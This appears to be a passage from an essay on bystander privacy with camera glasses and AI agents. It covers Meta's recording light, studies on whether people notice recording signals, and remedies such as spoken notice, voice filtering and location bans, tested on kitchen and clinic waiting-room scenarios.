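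Meta's main safeguard for bystanders is a white light on the frame of its glasses, which blinks while the wearer takes a photo or video to keep. The camera stops working if someone covers the light, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that an update also disables the camera if someone has tampered with or destroyed the light.

On most models, however, the light stays off when the camera serves an AI feature, such as translating a menu. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) gives as reasons that bystanders mainly want to know about pictures the wearer might share, and that people would stop noticing a light that came on with every question to the AI. Meta also promises steps such as removing key identifying information from the data its AI features use.

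The second reason is fair, since people do get used to signals. The first holds only if a picture taken for the AI goes no further, which the lawsuit disputes. It also exempts the kind of use an agent would make of a camera. The stakes may grow, because MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) describes a prototype that records sound continuously and takes a photo every few seconds. Meta's executives reportedly don't want the light on while the glasses record.

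### Whether people notice a signal

There is little direct evidence on how often bystanders notice a recording light. The best measurements come from a 2015 experiment on laptop webcams by Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, in *Somebody's Watching Me?* They turned on the webcam for ten seconds while 98 people worked at a laptop, and again while the same people filled in a paper form in front of it. 45% said afterwards that they had noticed the light during the computer task, but only 5% during the paper task. In a second experiment, large symbols on the screen raised these figures to 93% and 59%.

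The participants were using the laptops themselves, with the light directly in front of them. A bystander is usually further away and busy with something else, so the 5% is probably the better guide. Many of those who noticed the light didn't report that the camera was recording.

Cameras are hard to spot in glasses. In *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020), people watched a video of someone approaching with a wearable camera. Only 16% found the camera easy to notice when it was in glasses, compared with 87% for a GoPro. According to Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*, a New York Times columnist took 200 photos and videos in public with Meta's glasses and found that nobody looked at the recording light.

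*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China, 293 of them as potential bystanders. Even after learning where the light was and what it meant, only 41% of the bystanders thought such lights were enough. About 72% wanted a sound as well. Meta (2026) replies that it isn't practical to make a sound people can hear at a distance. Wearers may not want one either. The 15 wearers in *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024) wanted signals that bystanders could see clearly, but also ones that drew less attention.

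### Remedies in a kitchen and a waiting room

Suppose a user in the kitchen dictates a shopping list to an agent while their partner, their daughter and the daughter's friend talk nearby. Later, in a doctor's waiting room, the user, who is hard of hearing, has the agent listen for the receptionist to call their name.

A visible signal works reasonably well in the kitchen because the family can learn what it means and ask the user to stop, though the friend may not recognise it. In the waiting room, the other patients may miss the signal because they are reading or looking at their phones, much like the people with the paper form. A patient who does notice it can't easily leave without missing the appointment.

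Spoken notice is better for the friend. "The phone is taking down the shopping list" takes two seconds and gives her a chance to object, though a child may not feel able to object to an adult. In the waiting room, the user would have to make an announcement to strangers, reveal a hearing problem, and repeat the announcement whenever someone new came in. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 60% of wearers but only 35% of bystanders favoured spoken notice, perhaps because bystanders would have to rely on the wearer's good manners.

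The phone could also discard unknown voices before passing the sound to the agent. This would suit the shopping list, since the agent needs only the user's voice. If the partner calls out "and milk", the phone discards that too, unless the partner has registered their voice and so agreed to have it kept. In the waiting room, the filter would protect the other patients but also delete the receptionist's voice, the only one the user needs to hear. A detector that reports only whether someone has called the user's name would work better there, like the one for the kettle.

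Filtering voices raises a legal problem because the phone must analyse a stranger's voice to decide that it is unknown. Plaintiffs in Illinois are suing Fireflies, another meeting recorder, for allegedly making voiceprints of people who had not consented. Deleting the analysis at once, without sending it anywhere, should weaken such a claim. Wang and colleagues point out that bystanders can't tell that face-blurring software is working, so they may not trust it. Voice filtering has the same drawback.

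Switching off capture in certain places suits the waiting room best, because the clinic can decide for everyone and no patient has to confront another. According to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026), some schools, courts and restaurants have already banned camera glasses. Researchers have also proposed transmitters that would tell nearby devices not to record, but these work only if manufacturers agree to make their devices comply. A complete ban would stop the user from following what the receptionist says, so the clinic would need an exception for aids like the name detector. At home, the person who decides where capture is off may well be the one who wants the agent, and the daughter's friend has no say.

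Wang and colleagues propose varying protection by place, with simple signals in public, negotiation in semi-public places and automatic protection in sensitive ones. This is sensible, but their survey classed a hospital as semi-public, and strangers waiting for a doctor can't easily negotiate. Bystanders rated their concern there at 5.3 out of 7, higher than anywhere except a gym. The largest gap between wearers' and bystanders' concern was at a private party among friends, which suggests that owners can't rely on their own sense of what people close to them will mind.

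### Whether agents need a special rule

One can object that none of this is new. People have filmed strangers with their phones for years, and Meta points out that phones have no light to warn people they are being filmed. A phone running a voice recorder app on the kitchen table captures the same conversation an agent would. Recording laws already apply in both cases, and a special rule for agents could burden people with poor sight or hearing who depend on them.

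Someone filming with a phone normally has to raise it, so others can notice and then object or turn away. But an agent can start recording while its owner is in another room, and a company may receive the audio before the people recorded know about it. The cost of identifying a stranger from a transcript has also fallen to a few dollars.

These are good reasons for stricter limits, but they don't apply only to agents. When a person switches on Granola, for example, the others in the meeting are no better informed than if an agent had done it. The court in the Otter case didn't need a special rule for agents either, because the issue was whether the company had used other people's conversations for its own purposes.
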